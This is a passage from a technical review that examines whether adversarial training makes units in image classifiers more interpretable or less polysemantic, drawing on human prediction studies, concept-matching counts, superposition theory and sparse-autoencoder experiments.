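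Inversion is good evidence that the robust layer as a whole keeps track of visible content, but it is not evidence about single units. If *R*(*x*) and *R*(*y*) are the layer's activations for two images and *Q* is a rotation of the axes, as in Bau and colleagues' test, then

$$\|Q\,R(x) - Q\,R(y)\|_2 = \|R(x) - R(y)\|_2$$

The rotation does not change the distance that the program minimizes, so inversion would work just as well in a layer where every unit was a meaningless mixture of concepts. The same limit applies to *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks* (2022), which used inversion on the networks from this line of work to make images for an experiment with human observers.

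The images of single units are more relevant, but they do not establish that single units differ from other directions in the layer. In a robust network, perhaps any direction gives a recognizable picture, because few changes to an image can activate it without being visible. The main experiments do not test this by comparing single units with random mixtures of units. If the mixtures looked just as clear, the pictures would show that the network is robust but not that its individual units match concepts.

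### From recognizable images to human concepts

Later writers have often described these results more broadly, commonly as showing that adversarial training makes a network's internal workings easier to interpret. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, cite Engstrom and colleagues for the statement that robust networks have "neurons that correspond to human-understandable concepts". They offer reduced superposition as an explanation, because it can allow units to be monosemantic.

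Engstrom and colleagues write that units "consistently represent the same concepts" when visualized from different starting images, but their evidence consists of example images. They did not compare the units with a list of concepts, count how many units gave a recognizable picture, or ask observers to name the concepts. For two randomly chosen units, they show the three test images that activated each unit most and the three that activated it least, which leaves out the large range in between.

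More precisely, many units in the last layer of some robust ResNet-50s give recognizable images without regularization. This is compatible with the lower counts of object detectors in robust networks. "Stripes", one of the two features named in the paper, would count as a texture in Broden, and texture labels were among those that became more common in Chen and colleagues' robust networks. Units that respond to stripes or red limbs may well give much clearer pictures than a standard network's dog unit, but that would not show that they detect objects.

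A recognizable picture can also mislead about how a unit responds to photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), a simple classifier distinguished a robust ResNet-50's synthesized images from natural ones with 99.19% accuracy. The two kinds of image are evidently still very different, so a network could process them differently. The paper also describes how someone could alter a robust network so that different units give nearly identical visualizations. That would take deliberate tampering, but it means the pictures alone are not proof of what a unit does.

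### Asking people to predict a unit's response

If people understand what a unit responds to, they should be able to predict which images will activate it. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used this idea to compare nine networks, including a standard and a robust ResNet-50.

Each trial concerns one unit. The participant sees nine reference images that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly. Two new photographs, one strongly activating and one weakly activating, appear between the two sets, and the participant chooses the one that activates the unit more. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The reference images are ImageNet photographs in one version of the experiment. In the other, they are feature visualizations, synthesized to raise or lower the unit's activation.

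Zimmermann and colleagues sampled 84 units from each network by picking a random layer and then a random unit within it, so that the large late layers would not dominate the sample. For each network and type of reference image, 63 people recruited online completed 40 trials each, giving 30 responses per unit. Participants first had to pass practice trials, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed simple attention checks. The sample covers units throughout the network, whereas Engstrom and colleagues studied only the last layer before the output.

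The synthesized images also differed from theirs. Zimmermann and colleagues added a term that rewards variety among a unit's images, so that the images for a polysemantic unit would show more than one of the things it responds to. For each unit, they made this term as strong as they could while still producing images that activated the unit at least as much as any natural photograph. This makes the comparison between networks fairer, because a fixed strength would suit some networks better than others.

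The results depended on the type of reference image. With synthesized images, people did significantly better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the standard one, and Zimmermann and colleagues call the difference substantial. Of the seven networks in this version, the robust one significantly outperformed all but GoogLeNet. (They left out the two vision transformers because no generally accepted way of making visualizations for them existed.)

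People shown photographs scored about 80% for all nine networks, and most differences between networks were not significant. They scored 83% for the standard ResNet-50. The paper shows the scores for the robust network only in a bar chart, so the exact figures have to be calculated from the raw responses, which are public as the dataset *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Photographs helped people more than synthesized images did for every network tested with both, including the robust one.

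The study therefore supports part of the claim about cleaner features. Adversarial training made synthesized images more informative to people with no stake in the result, across many layers of the network. People who saw photographs did about equally well on most of the networks, so adversarial training did not clearly make the units themselves easier to predict. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that no training scheme they tested improved interpretability, which fits the photograph results better than the synthesized-image results.

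A true advantage of three or four percentage points for the robust network might still not have reached significance. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a gap of ten points, which they considered the smallest that would matter in practice. In their pilot study, scores varied between units with a standard deviation of about 15 points, so with 84 units per network, the difference between two networks has a standard error of about 2.3 points.

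Lower accuracy is an alternative explanation here too. With synthesized images, scores tended to fall as the networks' ImageNet accuracy rose, so it would again be useful to compare the robust ResNet-50 with a standard one whose training was stopped at the same accuracy.

### How much understanding the task requires

The photographs in the trials are extreme cases. For each unit, Zimmermann and colleagues drew the strongly activating reference photographs from the 180 that activated it most and the test photographs from the next 20. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images, so these 200 are roughly the top one in 6,000.

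Photographs are such useful references partly because participants can match them to the test photograph without knowing which feature the unit responds to. If a unit responds to feathers, for example, nearly all of its most activating photographs will show birds, and so will the test photograph. A participant can get the right answer by matching birds with birds. Synthesized images may isolate the feathers, which gives a more accurate idea of the unit but less help with the task.

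Polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things, can score well for a similar reason. If a unit responds to both dogs and car wheels, its reference photographs may include some of each. When the test photograph shows a dog, the participant only has to notice the dogs among the references to answer correctly.

Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder for the standard ResNet-50 and a ResNet-50 trained with CLIP by choosing less extreme test images while keeping the same references. When the test images came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, scores with photographs dropped sharply, and scores with synthesized images fell almost to chance. So even when people can identify the images that activate a unit most, they may have little idea of how it responds to other images. The harder versions did not include the robust network, so they don't show whether its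 advantage with synthesized images would hold on these harder tests.

### The objection to raw scores

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) argues that scores from this task are not comparable between networks. A participant can succeed by elimination. If all the weakly activating references show corn and one of the two test photographs also shows corn, the other must be the right answer. The participant can choose it without knowing what the unit responds to, only that it does not respond to corn.

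To measure how much this helps, they replaced the nine strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, at about position 25,000 out of 50,000. These images give little or no information about what activates the unit, so people who relied on them should have scored 50%. On the standard ResNet-50, 62 participants scored 60.0% over 2,480 trials (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%). On ViT-B/32, a vision transformer from the same 2023 study, 46 participants scored 53.6% over 1,840 trials (51.3% to 55.9%).

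ResNet-50 originally scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues found that ResNet-50 was only 23 points above its new baseline, while ViT-B/32 was 27 points above its own, so ViT-B/32 ranks higher on this measure.

But subtracting the baseline is only one way to correct for it. A network with a higher baseline has less room to improve, so gains can also be measured as a share of that room. ResNet-50 gained 23 of the 40 points between its baseline and a perfect score, and the transformer gained about 26 of 46. By this measure the networks are about equal, at roughly 57% each. The experiment gives good reason to distrust small differences in raw scores, but it does not show that the transformer is easier to interpret.

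Colin and colleagues did not recheck the robust network. Its baseline could be higher or lower than the standard network's 60%, and a difference as large as the 6.4 points between the two networks they did check could hide or create a modest advantage with photographs. The result with synthesized images has a related weakness, because their control used photographs. In a robust network, the images synthesized to lower a unit's activation may also be clearer, which would make elimination easier and could explain part of the network's advantage. Repeating the control with synthesized images from both ResNet-50s would show whether it does.

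Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two other tests. Participants either click where they expect a feature to be active in a new image or describe the feature in their own words. The researchers ran these tests on six vision transformers, none of them adversarially trained, and used features from sparse autoencoders instead of single units. Neither test has been run on the robust networks yet.

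Participants in their study were most confident when they described features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, yet this network had the lowest score for predicting where its features would be active, 71 compared with 86 for the best network. People can evidently feel that they understand a feature when they do not, which is a reason to be cautious about any claim based on how recognizable images look, including the claim about robust networks.

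### An automated version of the test

Human trials are too expensive for whole networks, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program. It uses DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people. For each test photograph *q*, the program computes

$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^{+}) - s(q, E^{-})$$

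where *s* is the average similarity between *q* and a set of reference images, *E*⁺ is the set that activates the unit strongly and *E*⁻ the set that activates it weakly. The probability of a correct choice is then

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^{+}) - \Delta(q^{-})]\big)$$

Here *q*⁺ and *q*⁻ are the strongly and weakly activating test photographs, σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and α is a constant fitted to the human results. A unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 trials.

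The automated score has a correlation of 0.98 with the human scores across the networks and conditions of the 2023 study. Across individual units the correlation is 0.80, and noise in the human responses limits it to about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues used the automated score to pick the 42 units predicted to be easiest and the 42 predicted to be hardest in each of two networks. New participants found the first group easier than randomly chosen units and the second group harder.

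They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. The robust ResNet-50 from the human study is among the 835, but the paper shows its score only in charts, so readers have to compare it with the standard ResNet-50 from a plot.

The list of networks also includes an Inception v3 and an Inception-ResNet v2 trained on adversarial examples, and three EfficientNets trained with AdvProp, which mixes ordinary and adversarial images. For all five, the list also has the same architecture without this training. The paper does not compare these pairs, which would be a weak test of robustness because networks like these may resist only mild attacks.

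Two other findings suggest how robust networks could score well on this kind of test while having fewer object detectors. Across the 835 networks, those with higher accuracy tended to have lower scores (correlation about −0.5). When Zimmermann and colleagues followed a standard ResNet-50 through training, its average score rose to about 0.93 in the first epoch, then declined as accuracy improved. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colors and basic shapes, which people recognize easily, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

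If adversarial training keeps a network closer to that early stage, its units could be easy to predict because they respond to simple things. This is uncertain, since the robust ResNet-50 had no clear advantage in the human test with photographs.

The automated score probably shares the weakness that Colin and colleagues found in the human task. It rises when the wrong photograph resembles the weakly activating references, so it rewards the elimination strategy. The ResNet-50 also scored above chance before any training, when its units could not have learned to detect anything. Zimmermann and colleagues note that those untrained units depended strongly on color, so matching the overall color of the images may have been enough to beat chance.

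### Easy to picture, easy to predict, or matched to a concept

These experiments test whether people can recognize what a unit's synthesized images show or predict which new images will activate it. A concept label instead indicates that the unit passes Network Dissection's threshold for a listed concept. Colin and colleagues criticize Network Dissection for treating such a match as if it were interpretability in general.

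A unit can have any one of these properties without the others. Many units in the standard ResNet-50 must be fairly easy to predict from photographs, given its score of 83%, even though unregularized synthesis from a standard network usually produces unrecognizable images. A unit that responds to a certain curve in an object's outline might be easy to picture and predict but match nothing in Broden.

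Conversely, in the worked example for Network Dissection, a unit passed the threshold for "dog" with only 12% of its active area on dogs. People might find such a unit hard to predict, because most of its active area falls on other things. A unit that responds to both dogs and wheels could also give a clear picture of a dog if the synthesis happened to produce a dog every time.

The units of robust networks are easier to picture, both in Engstrom and colleagues' examples and in the human test. It is unclear whether they are also easier to predict from photographs, because the only human comparison found no clear difference and nobody has measured the robust network's baseline. In the published counts, their matches with listed concepts shift toward colors or textures. These results don't contradict each other, but the statement that robust networks have units matching human concepts treats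 being easier to picture as evidence of matching listed concepts.

Researchers could measure all three properties on the same units. The public dataset from the 2023 study contains the synthesized images and the human responses for units in both ResNet-50s. Running Network Dissection on those units would show whether people find labelled units easier to predict than unlabelled ones, and whether a unit labelled "striped" is as easy to predict as one labelled "dog".

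## Whether units in robust networks respond to fewer unrelated things

A polysemantic unit can have a concept label, a clear synthesized image and a high predictability score, so none of these shows whether adversarial training makes units less polysemantic. Two studies provided more direct evidence by measuring how varied a unit's matches are, and they found small differences between robust and standard networks on ordinary images. Other researchers argue that adversarial training reduces superposition, which could let each unit respond to one thing. Their evidence comes from toy networks and sparse autoencoders and concerns whole layers more than single units.

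### Concepts matched per unit

Chen and colleagues counted every Broden concept that a unit matches with an IoU of at least 0.01. The average was 26.07 concepts per unit in the standard AlexNet and 22.43 in the robust one, about 14% fewer. ResNet-50 showed the same trend, and the robust networks had consistently lower averages across layers.

Chen and colleagues also looked at the photographs that most strongly activate the best "striped" unit in each layer of AlexNet. In the robust network, these show edges, bars, tools, grids and zebras. In the standard network, they are more varied and include curly patterns in conv4 and dog faces in conv5. They conclude that robust units respond to fewer kinds of input, which leaves an attacker fewer ways to activate them.

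Because Broden's labels overlap, however, a unit can match more concepts than the number of unrelated things it responds to. Suppose a unit is active on 1,000,000 pixels, all of them on dogs, and 400,000 of those are on dogs' heads. If the label "head" covers 3,000,000 pixels on all kinds of animals, the unit's IoU for "head" is 400,000 / 3,600,000, or about 0.11. The unit may also pass 0.01 for "ear", "leg" and "brown", in which case it matches five concepts, including "dog", although it responds only to dogs. A sky unit matches fewer, since the sky has no labelled parts. Robust networks have more sky units and fewer dog units, so their average number of matched concepts per unit could be lower even if every unit in both networks were monosemantic.

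A lower count can also mean that units match Broden's concepts less well. A unit that is active on random pixels matches no concept at the 0.01 cutoff, and a unit that responds to a curve in an outline might match very few.

Texture labels can have the opposite effect. Suppose a unit responds to edges and is active on 2% of the image area for every texture. With 47 textures of equal area, its IoU for each is 0.02 / (1 + 46 × 0.02), or about 0.0104. The unit then matches all 47 textures without preferring any of them. A more informative comparison would use units that have the same label in both networks and count related concepts, such as "dog" and "head", only once.

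### How closely a unit's images are related

Dong and colleagues proposed a consistency score that takes relatedness into account. For each ImageNet class *i*, they find the share *pᵢ* of a unit's activating images that show that class. They then measure the distance *d* between each pair of classes in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree from general to specific, and turn it into a relatedness value:

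$$a_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{d(w_i,w_j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \mathrm{consis}(n) = \sum_i\sum_j p_i\,p_j\,a_{ij}$$

*n* is the unit, *wᵢ* is the name of class *i*, and σ controls how quickly relatedness falls with distance. The score is the average relatedness between the classes of two randomly chosen images that activate the unit. It is 1 when all the images show the same class.

If half of a unit's images show one class and half show another, its score is 0.5 + 0.5*a*, where *a* is the relatedness of the two classes. In Dong and colleagues' illustration, two kinds of cat are 2 steps apart, and a Persian cat and a wolfhound are 4 steps apart. They do not give their value of σ. With σ = 2, a unit split between the two kinds of cat would score about 0.80, and a unit split between Persian cats and wolfhounds would score about 0.57.

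The table gives the average score of the units in the last convolutional layer.

| | Ordinary images, standard | Ordinary images, robust | Attacked images, standard | Attacked images, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0162 | 0.0161 | 0.0116 | 0.0121 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0296 | 0.0287 | 0.0187 | 0.0220 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.0261 | 0.0251 | 0.0133 | 0.0206 |

Robust training barely changed the scores on ordinary images, and the small changes were all decreases. For scale, a unit that responded equally to 38 unrelated classes would score about 0.026, close to the average for the standard ResNet-18. Under attack, the standard ResNet-18's score fell by half, while the robust version's fell by 18%. Robust training helped less in VGG-16 and only slightly in AlexNet.

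Like the concept count, this score depends on the kind of concept a unit detects. A unit that responds only to wheels is monosemantic, but the images that activate it show cars, bicycles, tractors and wagons, so it scores low. A unit for stripes would probably score even lower, because zebras and striped shirts are far apart in WordNet. Dong and colleagues' robust networks have more texture units, which should lower the average. The units in these networks could therefore have become less polysemantic without the score improving.

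The results on attacked images are also hard to interpret. The robust networks were trained against the same kind of one-step attack, with an added loss that discourages their features from changing when an image is attacked. Their higher scores show that attacks disturbed them less, but not that their units respond to fewer unrelated things. A unit can be easy to activate with an attack and still respond to only one thing in ordinary photographs.

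### How small interferences add up

Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition is a cause of adversarial examples, perhaps the main one. If they are right, training against attacks should reduce superposition, so we would expect units in robust networks to be less polysemantic.

Suppose a layer represents each feature *i* as a direction *vᵢ* of length 1, with strength *aᵢ*. To read the strength of a target feature *t*, the next layer projects the activations onto the target's direction:

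$$v_t\cdot h = a_t + \sum_{i\neq t} a_i\,c_i, \qquad c_i = v_t\cdot v_i$$

The first term is the target's true strength. The second is interference from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with the target's. Few features are active in an ordinary image, so the interference is small. A network can also learn a negative bias, a constant it subtracts so that small false signals fall below zero and disappear.

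Now suppose an attacker leaves the target feature alone but can change every other feature by up to δ. The reading changes most if the attacker raises each feature that overlaps positively with the target and lowers each one that overlaps negatively:

$$\Delta = \delta\sum_{i\neq t}|c_i|$$

With 100 overlapping features, overlaps of size 0.1 and δ = 0.05, each feature contributes only 0.005, but an attack that aligns the signs of the changes produces a total of 0.5. If the signs were random, most of the changes would cancel and the total would typically be about 0.05. A bias of −0.1 would therefore block the random changes but not the attack. The false signals that get through become inputs to the next layer, where they can add up again.

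The attacker gains less under an L2 limit on the changes. If the combined change to all the features, including the target, may not exceed *r*, the largest possible effect on the reading is

$$r\sqrt{1+\sum_{i\neq t}c_i^2}$$

When the directions spread evenly through the space, the quantity under the square root is the number of features per dimension. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the square root is √5, or about 2.2, so superposition makes the attack a little over twice as strong in this simplified case, which ignores the bias. Without superposition, the attacker can still alter the target feature directly and change the reading by *r*.

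The derivation also assumes that an attacker can adjust every feature separately. That is true in toy networks whose inputs are the features themselves. In an image classifier, the attacker controls pixels and has to find a pattern that moves many features in the right directions at once.

### Toy networks with fewer features per dimension

Gorton and Lewis tested the argument on the kind of toy network that Elimadi later used, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks on data of varying sparsity. Networks trained on sparser data stored more features per dimension and were more vulnerable to attack, except that vulnerability dipped when features formed opposite pairs, each pair sharing one axis.

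Next, they trained networks on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked inputs, using a one-step L2 attack of 10% of the input's size. At a given sparsity, these networks had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable to attack than standard ones. In the pair they examined closely, average interference between features was about twice as high in the standard network as in the robust one. Attacked inputs activated many interfering features in the standard network but few in the robust one.

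There is a slip in how the paper prints its main measure, features per dimension:

$$\frac{\|W\|_F^2}{n}$$

The numerator, the sum of the squared weights, roughly counts the features that the network represents, because each of these has a direction of length about 1 and each dropped feature has a length near 0. The setup uses *n* for the 100 input features and *m* for the 20 hidden dimensions. Dividing by *n* gives the share of features represented, which would stay at about 1 or below, but Gorton and Lewis say that values above 1 indicate superposition. The divisor should be the number of hidden dimensions, which Elimadi uses for the same kind of network. The slip does not affect the comparison between robust and standard networks, since the divisor is the same for both.

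The measure can also fall because the network shortens its feature directions without dropping any features. Elimadi addressed this by counting a feature as dropped only if its direction was shorter than 0.01, and still found that robust networks dropped more features. The result comes from sparsity levels between 0.78 and 0.90, which Elimadi chose because the effect was consistent there. At 0.98 and above, both kinds of network kept all their features.

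Dropped features may also be enough to explain the halved interference. If a network stops representing 30 of its 100 features, 70 × 69 of the original 100 × 99 ordered pairs remain, or about 49%. The average interference over all the original pairs would then fall by about half even if the remaining features overlapped as much as before. Gorton and Lewis also found that features were arranged very similarly in robust and standard networks. Adversarial training may therefore reduce interference more by removing features than by separating them.

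### Sparse autoencoders on robust ResNets

The true features of a real network are unknown, so Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders as an indirect measure of superposition. They used ResNet-18s from the public family of robust ImageNet networks, trained with L2 perturbation limits of 0, 1, 3 and 5, where 0 is standard training. They rescaled each network's activations to a common mean and spread, then trained autoencoders that could use only 8, 16 or 32 features at a time. At equal sparsity, the more robust networks consistently had lower reconstruction error.

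They describe the networks as ResNet-18s but say that the four stages produce 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 values per position, which are the widths of ResNet-50. The stages of ResNet-18 have widths of 64, 128, 256 and 512. Either the networks were ResNet-50s or the reported widths are wrong. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which, because a dictionary eight times the width of the last stage would have 16,384 features for ResNet-50 and 4,096 for ResNet-18. The inconsistency would not explain why the robust networks had lower error, provided that all four networks had the same architecture.

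Gorton and Lewis also counted how many dictionary features were active for ordinary and attacked images.

| Layer | Ordinary images | One-step attack | Multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| layer1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| layer2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| layer3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| layer4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

The multi-step attack nearly tripled the number of active features in the last stage, while the one-step attack hardly changed it. One would expect the increase if interference builds up from layer to layer, but it could also occur because an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations needs more features to describe unfamiliar ones. The published counts do not include random noise of the same size, which would be a useful control.

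### What better reconstruction implies about units

Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition should raise reconstruction error because the autoencoder has more features to model, more of them are active at once, and they are harder to tell apart. They write that they have no hypothesis for what else could lower the error.

One possible explanation is that robust networks have simpler activations. The detector counts suggest this, since robust networks have more units for colors and plain surfaces. If many units in a layer vary with a few shared signals, such as overall brightness or the main color, an autoencoder needs few features to reconstruct the layer. Rescaling each unit's activations does not remove these correlations between units. The robust networks are also less accurate, so their activations may carry less information about the image.

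Fewer features can mean less superposition, but the reconstruction error doesn't show whether a layer represents the same things more cleanly or represents less. To find out, researchers could train autoencoders on a standard network whose training was stopped when it reached the robust network's accuracy. They could also compare the reconstruction errors with those for a layer whose activations have the same correlations but are otherwise random.

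The inference from superposition to single units is even weaker, because units can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, a layer of 512 units could carry only 32 independent signals, with every unit a different random mixture of all 32 and therefore polysemantic. The layer would have no superposition, because it has far more dimensions than signals, and an autoencoder that may use 32 features at a time could reconstruct its activations exactly.

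Reconstruction error has the same limitation as representation inversion, because it does not depend on how features line up with units. If the activations and the autoencoder are rotated together, the feature values and the error stay the same, even if the rotation removes most of the layer's concept detectors. (This would hold only approximately in Gorton and Lewis's setup, because they rescale each unit separately.) A layer with a lower error could therefore still have any number of polysemantic units.

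Reducing superposition also does not necessarily make more units match human concepts. If a robust network stops representing "dog" but keeps "brown", its remaining features may interfere less and its units may be more monosemantic, but fewer units would match objects. Neither the toy networks nor the autoencoder results test whether reduced superposition makes units match human concepts.

### Adversarial training that adds features

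Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can increase the number of features. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculate each feature's share *pᵢ* of the total activation. The number of effective features is then

$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\right)$$

Four equally active features give *F* = 4. If one of them accounts for 97% of the activation and the others for 1% each, *F* is about 1.2. Their measure of superposition is *F* divided by the number of units in the layer.

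The experiments used multi-step adversarial training on small image sets and varied task difficulty and network size. The number of effective features rose to as much as twice the original in two-class problems but fell by up to 60% in ten-class problems, mostly in early layers. Among networks with a single hidden layer, those with 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes.

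In a full-width ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR10, the number of effective features fell in the early layers and rose sharply in the later ones. Khan and colleagues found fewer object units and more color units in the last layers of the same kind of robust network. If both results hold for one network, its later layers have more effective features but fewer object units.

That combination is possible partly because *F* measures how evenly activity is spread. Color features are active in nearly every image, so they could raise *F* even if the network represented no more things than before. *F* also depends on the autoencoder, and Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing only layers measured with the same settings.

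Bereska and colleagues' results do not directly contradict those of Gorton and Lewis on ImageNet. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and is a much harder task, and Bereska and colleagues expect the number of effective features to fall when a task is hard relative to the network's capacity. But their results do rule out the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition, because some networks gained effective features as they became more robust.

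The same paper gives a practical example of superposition falling while polysemanticity rises. Dropout lowered the number of effective features by up to 50%, although earlier work had found that it makes units more polysemantic. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network trained with dropout spreads each feature over several units so that the feature survives if one is dropped. This would leave room for fewer features, with more of them sharing each unit. If adversarial training spread features in a similar way, a robust network could have less superposition and more polysemantic units.

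### Whether less interference makes a network robust

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied interference between classes. Their simplest network receives evidence for *k* classes, compresses it into *m* dimensions, and must name the class with the most evidence. For this network they prove which small change most increases the score of a wrong class *b* relative to the correct class *a*:

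$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_b - w_a)$$

Here *W*ₑ is the matrix that compresses the inputs, and *w* is the direction the network uses to read out a class. The best attack therefore raises every input whose direction points toward the wrong class and lowers every input whose direction points away from it, including inputs that belong to unrelated classes. Projected gradient descent found attacks that had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with this predicted attack. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

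They then trained vision transformers on CIFAR10 with a narrow layer just before the ten class scores. Widening this layer reduces the overlap between class directions. The fourth column of the table gives accuracy on images attacked within an L-infinity limit of 2/255.

| Width of the narrow layer | Average overlap of class directions | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on attacked images |
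|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The overlaps were good predictors of which other classes an attack would raise or lower with the narrowest layer (correlation 0.89), but poor ones with the widest (0.16). Attacks succeeded almost equally often at every width. As the layer widened, overlap fell by four fifths, but accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 percentage points. Among images the network had classified correctly before the attack, the share it still classified correctly under attack fell slightly, from 20% to 15%.

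Stevinson and colleagues use the steady accuracy under attack to argue that vulnerability is not just a result of reduced capacity. The same result also shows that reducing interference in the last layer did not make these classifiers robust. This does not refute Gorton and Lewis, because earlier layers may still have had plenty of superposition. It fits Stevinson and colleagues' conclusion that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, since an attack can use other weaknesses where there is no interference. They leave it to future work to determine how adversarial training changes the arrangement of features.

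The reverse question is whether making features more monosemantic makes a network more robust. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary features with two more monosemantic kinds. All came from ResNet-18s trained without labels to give similar features to altered versions of the same image. They produced one monosemantic kind by setting negative feature values to zero during training, and the other by adding a sparse autoencoder to an ordinary network. They then trained a simple classifier on each set of features, using 100 ImageNet classes.

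With correct labels, the three classifiers were about equally accurate, at 66.2% to 66.8%. When 90% of the training labels were wrong, accuracy fell to 34.4% with ordinary features, 45.9% with autoencoder features and 48.1% with non-negative features. The monosemantic features also did better when noise or a change of style altered the test images.

These experiments do not test resistance to adversarial examples. Wrong labels change what the classifier learns, but not the images. Random noise alters the images, but it is a poor substitute for an attack because random interference mostly cancels out, while an attacker makes it add up. Resistance to attacks does not guarantee resistance to noise either, and Chen and colleagues' robust GoogLeNet is an example.

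Sparsity, rather than monosemanticity, may explain some of the gain. A classifier with only a few active features per image has fewer ways to fit wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues theoretically compare a feature that carries one signal, *x*₁, with one that mixes two, *x*₁ − *x*₂. The mixed feature separates two classes better when the labels are correct, but the single-signal feature does better when at least a quarter of the labels are wrong. This gives a reason why mixed features would be fragile with noisy labels, but doesn't explain why adversarial training would remove them.

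### Autoencoder features in robust and standard networks

No study from 2026 appears to have given concept labels to the autoencoder features of robust and standard image networks. In the nearest work, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) continued training GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, both with and without attacks on its internal word representations. The main test was to work out which of two people named in a sentence should be named next. The two versions were almost equally accurate, at 99.6% and 99.4%, which gives this comparison an advantage over most of those on image networks.

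Autoencoders of equal size and sparsity reconstructed the robust model with 2.65% lower error. On the test sentences, 1,196 features were active in the robust model and 1,612 in the standard one, a reduction of 26%. So the pattern that Gorton and Lewis found can also appear when accuracy on a task barely changes, at least in a language model. (On a second task, which involved comparing years, the robust model did worse.)

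Elimadi also found that the variance of the activations was concentrated in fewer directions under stronger adversarial training. This supports the simpler-activations explanation, since an autoencoder can reconstruct such activations more easily even if their features overlap just as much.

The robust model's simpler representation did not always come with a simpler mechanism. Elimadi searched for the smallest set of internal connections that could reproduce the model's behavior on the sentences. Recovering 95% of the behavior took 2,000 connections in the robust model and 16,000 in the standard one, but recovering 70% took 1,000 in the robust model and 512 in the standard one. The features have no labels, so it is also unclear whether the robust model's smaller set at 95% is easier for people to understand.

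A similar experiment on image networks could measure polysemanticity more directly than any study so far. An autoencoder's decoder shows how strongly each feature contributes to each unit. For a given unit, researchers could list the features with large contributions, label them with CLIP-Dissect, group related ones, and count the groups. Grouping is necessary because a dictionary may split "dog" into several breeds or poses, which would make a dog unit look polysemantic. Researchers could compare the counts at several attack limits using the public ResNets, and use the labels to see whether any drop came from losing objects, colors or something that has no name.
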